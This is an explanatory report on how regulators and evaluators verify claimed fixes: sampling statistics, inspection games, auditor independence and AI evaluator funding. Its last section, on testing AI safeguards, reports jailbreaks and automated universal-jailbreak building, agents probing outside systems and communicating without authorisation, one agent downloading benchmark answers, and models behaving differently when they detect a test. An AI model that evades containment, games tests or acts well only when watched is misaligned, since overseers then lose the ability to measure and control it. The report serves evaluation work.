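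Better checks also help in larger samples, because the number of checks required is roughly proportional to one over the catch rate. If reading the records catches 30% of false reports and testing the system catches 90%, an assessor looking for ten false reports among 200 needs about 170 record reviews or 57 tests. Testing is therefore cheaper if a test costs less than three times as much as a review. This arithmetic assumes that misses are independent. If all ten reports are false for the same reason, such as a scanner that can't reach certain machines, an assessor who relies on that scanner will miss all ten no matter how many reports they check.

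### What counts as too many

Nobody knows D, the number of defective items, in advance, so the assessor has to choose a value. The IAEA bases its choice on harm, so it wants to find at least one defect if enough items are defective for someone to have obtained a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. That is roughly enough for a bomb, and it could be missing from many containers rather than one.

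A regulator of power companies could reason the same way. If late updates to office software matter only when they are widespread, D can be 10 or 20 and checking a sample is enough. But if a single exposed login page could let an attacker operate a substation, D is 1, and the regulator should check every reported fix of that kind.

The total number of reports matters less than people tend to expect. For very large populations, US meat and poultry inspectors use a simpler formula. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of finding at least one violation as *1 − (1 − v)^n*, where *n* is the number of samples and *v* is the share of items in violation. If 5% are in violation, 59 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are ten thousand items or ten million. That is only eight more than are needed for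 200 reports. If 1% are in violation, the same chance requires 299 samples.

### What real samples can support

NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) suggests a sample of 29 for any list of 101 to 1,000 items, such as firewalls or relays. Perfect checks on 29 of the 200 reports would miss all ten false ones about 20% of the time. If 20 reports were false, the checks would miss all of them about 4% of the time. The sample size is consistent with the handbook's stated margin of error of ten percentage points, so it suits an auditor looking for a widespread problem. Auditors could check fewer than 29 items if they judged that a utility posed little risk or had good internal controls, provided they wrote down why.

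The same arithmetic helps interpret FERC's yearly review of lower-risk violations. In its Federal Register notice (2024), FERC reported that staff found all 62 sampled violations adequately fixed, with the root cause clearly identified and no material misrepresentation by the utilities. The year before, FERC found the fixes adequate for all 65 sampled violations.

In the larger of the two programmes in the 2024 review, staff checked a sample of 30 out of 889 cases and found no failed fixes. This supports only the conclusion that the share of failed fixes was probably below about 9%, because a random sample of 30 would have had a 5% chance of missing every failure even if there were 83. Adding the previous year's 31 clean cases out of 946 lowers this limit to about 5%. Both figures assume that staff could recognise a failed fix from files that came largely from the utilities. Staff evidently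 read the paperwork with some care, since the 2023 review caught errors in it, including three incomplete or slightly wrong descriptions.

### Choosing at random or by risk

Random selection is the only method that lets an assessor generalise from the sample to all the reports. The NERC handbook warns that when auditors pick items by judgment, they deliberately bias the sample, and the results "cannot be extrapolated to the larger population". Because random selection could pick any report, an operator also cannot count on a false one going unchecked. The disadvantage is that most of the checks go to fixes that are sound, trivial or both.

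Choosing by risk directs the checks to reports that are more likely to be false or would do more harm if they were. Suppose the assessor's criteria mark 40 of the 200 reports as high-risk. The assessor can then spend the 51 checks entirely at random, or check all 40 and draw the other 11 at random from the remaining 160. The better choice depends on where the ten false reports are:

| Location of the ten false reports | Average number found by 51 random checks | Average number found by 40 high-risk and 11 random checks |
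|---|---|---|
| Eight are among the high-risk reports | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| They are spread evenly | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| All are among the low-risk reports | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Good criteria triple the number of false reports found, and useless criteria find as many on average as random selection does. The last row shows the dangerous case, which an operator who knows the criteria can cause deliberately by making sure the high-risk fixes are genuine and cutting corners on the rest. The mixed sample would then miss all ten false reports 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the random sample. A regulator might still accept this if the low-risk fixes really do matter less, because it would have pushed the operator to do the important work.

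Most regimes mix the two methods. Under NERC's handbook, auditors start with a random sample and add hand-picked items, for example when the equipment has a history of problems. US bank examiners also use both, according to the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks. The random sample shows how common problems are and whether the risk criteria work. If it keeps turning up false reports among fixes rated low-risk, the assessor should change the criteria.

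Auditors can also divide a list into groups and sample from each. The handbook gives the example of a utility with three 345-kilovolt substations and seven 230-kilovolt ones. A simple random sample of four would miss all three 345-kilovolt substations one time in six, but sampling from each group guarantees that at least one is included.

### Predictable samples and unannounced checks

If an operator can guess which fixes an assessor will check, it can prepare those and neglect the others, and the sample then reveals little about its fixes as a whole. Assessors can guard against this by keeping the selection secret until the last moment. Under the NERC handbook, auditors pick items with software that makes random choices determined by a starting number, or "seed", and they keep the seed confidential so that the utility can't reproduce the list.

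Limiting travel makes samples more predictable. For physical visits, the handbook suggests four sites at any utility that has five or more, and lets the team choose them without randomising. One example it gives of a selection criterion is "substations within a 60-mile radius". That saves a day's driving, but a utility that has been through a few audits could work out that auditors don't visit its remote substations. Auditors could still avoid most of the driving by choosing three sites for convenience and drawing the fourth at random from the whole territory.

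Auditors can announce an audit without revealing in advance which items they will check. Audits of the grid's cybersecurity rules begin with a 90-day notification, after which the utility has ten business days to fill in lists of its equipment and other items, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Tips and Reminders* (2023). Only after the utility submits these lists does the audit team pick items from them and ask for detailed evidence on each, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026).

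How much advance notice matters depends on the fix. Ninety days is plenty of time to install a forgotten patch, and a utility that does so is safer. But its earlier completion report was still false, and an auditor who checks only the machine's current state will record that report as true. To catch this, the auditor has to ask for records showing when the patch was installed. An unannounced check is better when the fix is a habit, such as promptly removing access when someone changes jobs, just as it is for retests of how staff respond to alarms.

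Unannounced visits also have drawbacks. The right engineer may be on holiday, the site may be unsafe to enter without an escort, and the visit may interrupt urgent work. A compromise is to announce that an assessor will come at some point during the year, then give a day's notice of the visit.

### When a false report pays

The number of false reports, treated as fixed so far, may depend on the checks themselves, because an operator may decide whether to file one partly by how likely it is to be caught. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation, in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they may have an interest in violating. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. The models were first used for disarmament in the 1960s and later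 for accounting, insurance and pollution, according to the survey *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

In a simple model, an operator that files a false report saves g, the cost of the repair it did not make. The regulator checks the report with probability p, and a check exposes the falsehood with probability q. An operator that is caught must make the repair after all, which cancels the saving, and pay a fine F.

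The operator gets away with it with probability 1 − pq and gains g. With probability pq it is caught and loses F. Its average gain is therefore (1 − pq)g − pqF, compared with zero for an honest report. The average gain is zero or less, so that lying does not pay, when:

*pq ≥ g / (g + F)*

Suppose that a false report saves a utility $2 million and that a check exposes it 80% of the time. If the fine is $350,000, the amount the Los Angeles utility paid, the right-hand side is 2/2.35, or 85%. Even if the regulator checks every report, pq is only 80%, so no amount of checking will deter this utility. If the regulator checks every report, the fine must be at least $500,000 to deter it. With a fine of $13 million, the right-hand side falls to 13%, and the regulator needs to check only one report in six.

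Fines and checks can therefore partly replace each other. A regulator that checks 51 of 200 reports, as in the earlier example, needs a fine of about $7.8 million to make this particular lie unprofitable. One that checks a tenth of them needs $23 million. The results also depend on whether offenders who are caught keep their gains, as they do in the model in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025). The condition then becomes pq ≥ g/F, and the $13 million fine requires checking about one report in five. This assumption may be more realistic when the gain comes from delay, since a plant that has run for an extra two months has already sold the electricity.

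### Why the inspector has to commit

The condition above treats the rate of checking as fixed, but inspectors also respond to incentives. If every report is true, checking them wastes money, and a regulator under pressure will cut back. Operators then have a reason to lie, which makes checking worthwhile again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the standard result for this kind of game. Some violations and some inspections continue in the game's only equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

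*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* shows that at this equilibrium, the rate of violations depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, and the rate of inspection depends only on the violator's gain and punishment. Suppose a check costs the regulator $20,000 and catching a false report is worth $400,000 to it. Checking breaks even when 5% of reports are false, so the share of false reports settles at 5%. If lawmakers double the fine, the regulator can halve its checks, and the share stays at 5%.

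A regulator can escape this by committing to a rate of checking and keeping to it even when the results are good. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, while the inspected party counts the visits. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the inspected party behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. FERC's yearly sample resembles such a commitment, because it goes ahead however few problems turned up in the previous one.

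The qualification "as long as any inspections remain" matters when a regulator can make only one visit a year. If it visits in January, the operator knows it will not be inspected again that year. The regulator could instead draw lots every quarter, with a one-in-four chance of a visit each time. It would still make one visit a year on average, but an operator that had just been inspected could be inspected again the next quarter. The drawback is that about a third of operators would get no visit in a given year, which a regulator may find hard to explain after an accident.

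### Whether operators behave this way

The deterrence condition assumes that the operator is rational, knows the penalty and the chance of being caught, and loses nothing beyond the penalty if caught. Each assumption sometimes fails. Operators act on the inspection rate they believe in, which may be well above or below the real one. The penalty is uncertain until a court or regulator sets it. A company that is caught may also lose customers or contracts, and its managers may lose their jobs. These losses can be far larger than the fine, which makes deterrence easier than the formula implies and may be why a small fine sometimes works.

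Another difficulty is that an employee files the report, but the company pays the fine. A technician who closes a ticket early avoids an awkward conversation with his manager, so the company has to give him a reason not to, for instance by checking tickets itself. Fines also can't deter mistakes that the person filing the report doesn't know about, though a large fine may persuade the company to look harder for them.

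The nuclear plants that added guards before announced mock attacks are some evidence that operators respond to expected checks. But they were responding to a known test date, and the example does not show whether more frequent checks produce more honest reports.

FERC's samples can't settle how much the inspection rate matters either. In the 2024 review, staff examined about 18% of the cases in one programme and 3% in the other, and found no failed fixes in either. If the rate had a large effect, the programme with fewer checks might have more failures, but the samples are too small to reveal a modest difference, the two programmes handle violations of different seriousness, and regional bodies had already reviewed the cases.

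To learn whether more checking reduces false reports, a regulator could randomly assign operators to a high or low rate of checking and tell them which applies. A year later, it would test the same number of randomly chosen reported fixes in both groups, with equal thoroughness, and compare the shares that turned out to be false. Comparing operators that are already heavily or lightly inspected would be misleading, because regulators more often inspect the operators they distrust. More inspections would then go together with more false reports even if each inspection prevented some.

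## Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor can test a fix well, find that it has failed and still report that it works. The temptation is greatest when the audited organisation chooses and pays the assessor and can hire a different one next time, as US defence contractors can with the private firms that certify them. By passing the fix, the assessor avoids the risk of losing the client and may attract others who want an easy assessment.

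An assessor can usually keep a client happy without lying outright, by testing fewer machines, accepting a screenshot instead of asking to see the system, or treating a doubtful result as a pass. Competition on price makes this worse, because assessors who check very little can charge less, and an organisation that only wants the certificate has no reason to pay more.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

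The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly outside audit since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether a different arrangement would make these audits more honest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

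Under the usual arrangement, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. As formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

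Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new arrangement, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. It had four parts:

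- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

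Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare the two arrangements:

| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
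| Excess of passing results in auditors' readings over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

Auditors hired by the plants seem to have invented many readings just under the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which would pass without looking suspiciously good. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% did in the repeat readings. The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations at plants assigned to them by lottery, so the improvement was not just due to better firms signing up.

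About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so an honest audit carried little risk of a harsh penalty for a plant slightly above them.

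The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had some reason to believe the extreme readings were genuine, but the evidence that the arrangement made auditors more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much it reduced pollution.

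### Why the parts work together

The researchers introduced the lottery, the central pool and the repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, which hints that the pay helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change at that time could have caused the jump.

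Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the parts would do little alone, and an example supports this. An audit team in Gujarat could take on at most 15 plants. Suppose a team has 15 clients and one threatens to leave unless it gets a false pass. The team would lose that client by refusing, but by agreeing it would risk losing its certification and all 15 clients. It does better by refusing if the chance of losing its certification over a false pass is greater than one in 15.

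If all 15 clients want a false pass, a team that refuses them all loses all its business, which is also the worst that can happen to a team that agrees and gets caught. Without a fine, repeat readings can't make honesty more profitable than cheating, however frequent they are. Assigning auditors by lottery solves this because the plants can't replace their auditor. But without repeat readings, an auditor chosen by lottery could still take the fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe.

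The experiment concerned pollution, and some of the package would be harder to apply to security. A second team can repeat a chimney reading with the same equipment, and a second assessor can recheck a firewall setting almost as easily. But two honest penetration testers may find different routes into the same network, so paying them according to how closely their results agree would penalize the one who found more.

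### What happened afterwards

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, CAG, reviews 26 pollution audits from 2017 to 2019, when the regulator was assigning the auditors. Only six of the audits calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors, and the regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing calculations.

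This does not contradict the experiment. The national auditor looked at few audits, and many came from refineries, power stations and other plants unlike the textile factories in the experiment. It also did not compare them with audits from before 2015. Readings taken on different days can also differ for innocent reasons. But the review suggests that assigning auditors achieves little if the regulator doesn't follow up on what they submit.

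India's 2025 national rules do not require the Gujarat arrangement. A company can hire its own auditor for self-compliance, or the authorities can assign one. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules forbid auditors from having other financial ties to the industries they audit, but do not mention the conflict of interest created by the audit fee itself.

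### Who pays, and who comes back

A much larger observational study points in the same direction. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand buying its goods paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

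No second team repeated these audits, so some of the differences may reflect real differences in factory conditions. A factory that pays for its own audit may be better run, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because managers corrected those found last time. The Gujarat experiment makes leniency a more plausible explanation for the effect of payment, but there is no similar evidence for returning auditors.

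The results suggest that auditors find more problems when they are experienced in auditing and fewer when they already know the client. A regulator that wants strict audits should therefore prefer experienced auditors who have never visited the site. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services.

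Concern for reputation can also make assessors stricter. Customers and regulators don't trust certificates from an assessor known for leniency, so an organisation with nothing to hide may pay more for a strict assessor. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, but the effect was evidently too weak to keep most reports honest. It should be stronger where a few large firms dominate the market and have more to lose, though Duflo and colleagues point out that recent US history gives little confidence in that.

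### Other ways to choose and pay

Government inspectors don't depend on the organisations they inspect for their pay. The main difficulty is having enough of them. Nearly half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, according to Mongabay-India. In Gujarat, the number of permits the regulator had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020, and in 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Inspectors can also come under political pressure, especially when a government wants to attract industry.

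A levy-funded pool lets a regulator use private assessors without giving the organisations they assess control over their pay. Each organisation pays a compulsory charge, which an independent body uses to hire assessors. If the assessors' fee is too low, they will skip work, and if the fee is too high, the industry will overpay. Organisations also have a reason to lobby the body, and careful ones may resent paying as much as those that need more checking.

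Assigning assessors by lot prevents an organisation from choosing a lenient one and costs almost nothing. But the lottery may pick someone who has never seen the equipment, and if only two or three firms are qualified, the result is much more predictable than it seems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning assessors for longer than a year where understanding a client takes a lot of work. A regulator could draw from a list of firms qualified for the type of system being assessed, fix the term at three years, and bar the client from ending it early.

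Rotation limits how friendly an assessor and client can become. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next auditor also wanted to please the plant. Each change also discards what the previous assessor learned. Changing the people while keeping the firm preserves some of that knowledge. It also fits the finding of Short and colleagues, which was about individual auditors who returned.

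The failed system in Gujarat also used accreditation. To work, accreditation probably needs spot checks and a real chance that an assessor who passes bad fixes will lose the right to assess anyone. Repeating a fifth of the assessments as thoroughly as the originals adds about a fifth to the cost. That is much cheaper than replacing the whole market, but the organisation still chooses its assessor, and the case of the 15 clients shows how that can undermine the checks.

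Insurers have a financial reason to find out whether a fix works, because they pay if it fails. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces this idea to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜVs, Germany's best-known inspection bodies. However, an insurer cares only about losses its policy covers. If an attack on a substation would mostly harm people who can't sue the utility, the insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough inspection. It may also find it cheaper to raise the premium than to send an inspector.

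Strict rules on independence also exclude some people with the necessary expertise, because those who understand a complicated system have often worked for the company that built it or for one of its competitors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls such a setup a recipe for "cultural capture" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

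### Who pays AI evaluators

METR, a US non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, depends mostly on donations. In October 2024 a group of philanthropists committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and RAND, according to RAND (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. This general policy covers OpenAI. This year METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for advanced models.

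METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. Over three weeks, a thief used one of METR's stolen keys to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free (METR, 2026). The sum is presumably at the developer's prices, so the credits may have cost the developer much less, but without them METR would have had to find the money elsewhere. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

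Access may matter more than money here. An evaluator that takes no fee still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and a developer that dislikes the results can invite someone else next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Anthropic has given six METR researchers access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. By refusing payment, METR avoids one of the pressures on auditors in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator.

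An evaluator that relies on donations can lose its funding at any time. Donors who worry about AI may also be more willing to fund an evaluator that reports alarming results, which would bias it toward alarm rather than reassurance. Money doesn't solve the shortage of people either. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

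Public oversight also relies partly on charitable funding. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, says the European AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It describes a $500,000 grant to the non-profit FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for use by a consortium working for the office.

Commercial evaluators can grow without donations, but may have other business with the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Accenture's position resembles that of the auditors in the research who hoped to sell other services, though this is not evidence that Accenture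 will be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts.

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that calls for disclosing conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to please the developer. A rule against selling other services to a developer under evaluation would remove it. The rule would also exclude some large firms that have the staff to do the work.

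From 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If "commission" means that each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be close to the one that failed in Gujarat. The auditors may be more careful of their reputations than the small firms in Gujarat were, but someone else should still repeat part of their work.

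Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that the top companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool money. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to meet set criteria and would have a protected way to report interference. Assessors working with a single company would rotate after a fixed period.

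The cost seems modest. At 0.05%, a company would pay one dollar into the fund for every $2,000 it spent on development. The weaker point is that companies would join voluntarily and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. A company unhappy with its assessments could threaten to stop contributing, and if a few companies supplied most of the money, the fund would have to take the threat seriously. A legal duty to pay would prevent such threats.

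The proposal also lacks an equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings. The fund could set aside money for a second evaluator to rerun a random selection of tests on the same version of the model. Honest evaluators might still disagree about how dangerous the model is, but a rerun could show whether the first evaluator had done the tests and reported the results accurately. The developer would have to keep that version available and give the second evaluator access to it, and the fund could not guarantee either by paying for the rerun.

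## Testing whether an AI safeguard works as reported

Even an honest, well-paid evaluator can pass a bad AI safeguard if the tests are too few or too easy. An assessor can mostly tell whether a firewall setting is right by reading it, but an AI model's safeguard has to handle requests nobody has written yet, and it may respond differently to the same request each time.

### What developers claim

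The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reviews the safeguards that members of this industry body use or are studying. The table covers four common kinds of safeguard and gives an observation that would disprove each claim. An AI agent here is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools.

| Safeguard | What the developer claims | What would prove the claim false |
|---|---|---|
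| Refusal training | The model itself declines dangerous requests. | With the other safeguards off, the model gives useful help more often than the developer reported. |
| Filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers. | Dangerous answers reach users more often than reported, or part of the product runs without the filter. |
| Monitoring | Staff learn of dangerous activity in time to stop it. | A dangerous action causes no alert, or one that nobody acts on in time. |
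| Isolation | An agent cannot reach systems outside its test environment. | The agent makes one connection to an outside system. |

The claim about isolation is absolute, so a single counterexample refutes it. Claims about refusals and filters are usually about rates, so one harmful answer refutes them only if the developer claimed the safeguard never fails.

Developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data or by training the model to "unlearn" it. The Forum warns that unlearning may be reversible with modest effort. A model's failure to answer a set of dangerous questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

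Most developers rely on several layers of safeguards. Suppose refusal training fails on 10% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail on 0.5% of dangerous requests. But if every request the filter misses also gets past the refusal training, both fail on 5%, and the refusal training adds no protection beyond the filter. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards separately to help locate weaknesses, and together to get a clearer picture of the whole system. Only the combined test can show which of the two figures is right.

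### How many trials are enough

Most software does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so repeating an old attack once is informative. But AI models usually produce their answers partly at random, so an unchanged model might refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, found a way to take over the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the attack succeeded about half the time. Even if OpenAI had changed nothing, a single repeat of the attack would have failed about half the time, and that failure could have been mistaken for proof of a fix. Five repeats would all have failed only about 3% of the time.

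Testing a filter takes many more trials. Suppose the AI company with the chemical-plant problem tests its repaired filter on 200 dangerous requests and four get through. The measured failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. If it were 5%, four or fewer failures would occur in only about 3% of such tests. If it were 0.5%, four or more would occur in about 2%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, therefore runs from about 0.5% to 5%. This test can't settle whether the filter blocks 99% of these requests or 96%.

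The uncertainty is greater when the company wants to show an improvement. Suppose the old filter let through ten of 200 requests and the new one lets through four, a drop of more than half. Even if the two filters were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

A clean result is also less reassuring than it looks. By the meat inspectors' formula, 300 clean trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1% (0.99^300 is 4.9%). At a rate of 1%, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is:

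*0.99^1000 = 0.004%*

At least one attempt would almost certainly succeed, and on average ten would. Testers would need about 58,000 trials without a successful attack to show, with the same confidence, that 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of all failing. A computer can run that many trials, but a team of experts can't write that many serious attacks by hand.

Someone must also decide what counts as a failure, because an answer that gets past the filter may be too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers models without their usual restrictions, partly so that the testers could score harmful answers precisely. Testers also need to include some harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

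### Attackers who adapt

These calculations treat attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. That may be roughly true of 1,000 strangers who each ask a dangerous question once, but not of one attacker who notices what the filter blocked and rewrites the next request to avoid it. The attacker's chances improve with each attempt, so a success rate measured on requests that testers wrote in advance is likely to be too low.

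One user's success can also raise everyone else's chances. A jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different dangerous requests. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next user's chance of success may jump from under 1% to nearly 100% until the developer responds. Failures are also connected, because a thousand copies of a request that the filter recognises will probably all fail. Someone who doesn't adapt is therefore less of a threat than the calculation suggests.

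According to Anthropic, government testers built an automated system that improves attacks step by step, and it turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. A fixed list of test requests would probably not have included the resulting jailbreak.

For this reason, testers also report the hours and expertise they needed to defeat a safeguard and the number of alarms they set off. The alarms matter because a developer can ban a user who keeps triggering them. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 3% chance of a ban. An attacker who fails ten times before succeeding will avoid a ban about 74% of the time, but one who fails 200 times will avoid it only 0.2% of the time. A safeguard that causes 200 failures is therefore useful even though someone with unlimited attempts can defeat it.

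Banned attackers can open new accounts, though, and several people can share the work of finding a jailbreak. The effort figure also covers only the first discovery, because copying a published jailbreak takes almost no effort.

If testers could not defeat a safeguard, the report should state how much time they had. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

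### Different versions and settings

Apple's engineers brought back an old flaw when they reorganised their code. A new version of an AI model can similarly undo a fix, and the change is harder to trace because training can alter the model's behaviour on tasks nobody meant to affect.

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes a review of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. During the run, agents probed computer systems outside their task at a rising rate, and the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose. A test early in that run would have given too favourable a picture of the finished model. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI was measuring behaviour, not retesting a particular fix.

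The settings a model runs with can matter more than its version. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer systems outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The figure comes from the company's own test, which the technical report calls preliminary. If it is even roughly right, a safety test of the public product is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a laboratory.

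Testers often have good reasons to switch safeguards off. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, disabled the models' cyber filters for a hacking test with live internet access because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted targets, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those events do not establish that customers could get the public version to do the same, because customers' requests pass through the filters. A good result with the filters on would also not cover models that a developer runs internally without them.

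### Models that detect a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Selsam was giving an expert warning rather than reporting a measurement.

An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs in September 2026 guessed which public benchmark its task came from, then downloaded the benchmark's questions to search for the answer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This agent looked for a shortcut and didn't start behaving better, but a model that can identify a benchmark could also behave better during the test than it does at other times.

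Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks in real use, but never in a task that looks like a test. If nine out of ten of an evaluator's tasks look like tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more of the same tasks would narrow the margin of error around 0.5% without moving the estimate closer to 5%.

The problem of models detecting tests is most serious for refusal training and other attempts to shape a model's behaviour. A network block works the same way whether or not the model has detected a test. But testers learn nothing about the block if the model doesn't try to get past it, so they can instruct the model to try to escape.

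Testers can also use real work instead of invented tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI replayed a small number of internal sessions in which a model had taken unauthorised actions, this time with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI reported that those it missed were all of low severity. This was a proper retest in one respect, because it used the sessions that had revealed the problem. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and the monitoring may not perform as well on new incidents as it did on old ones.

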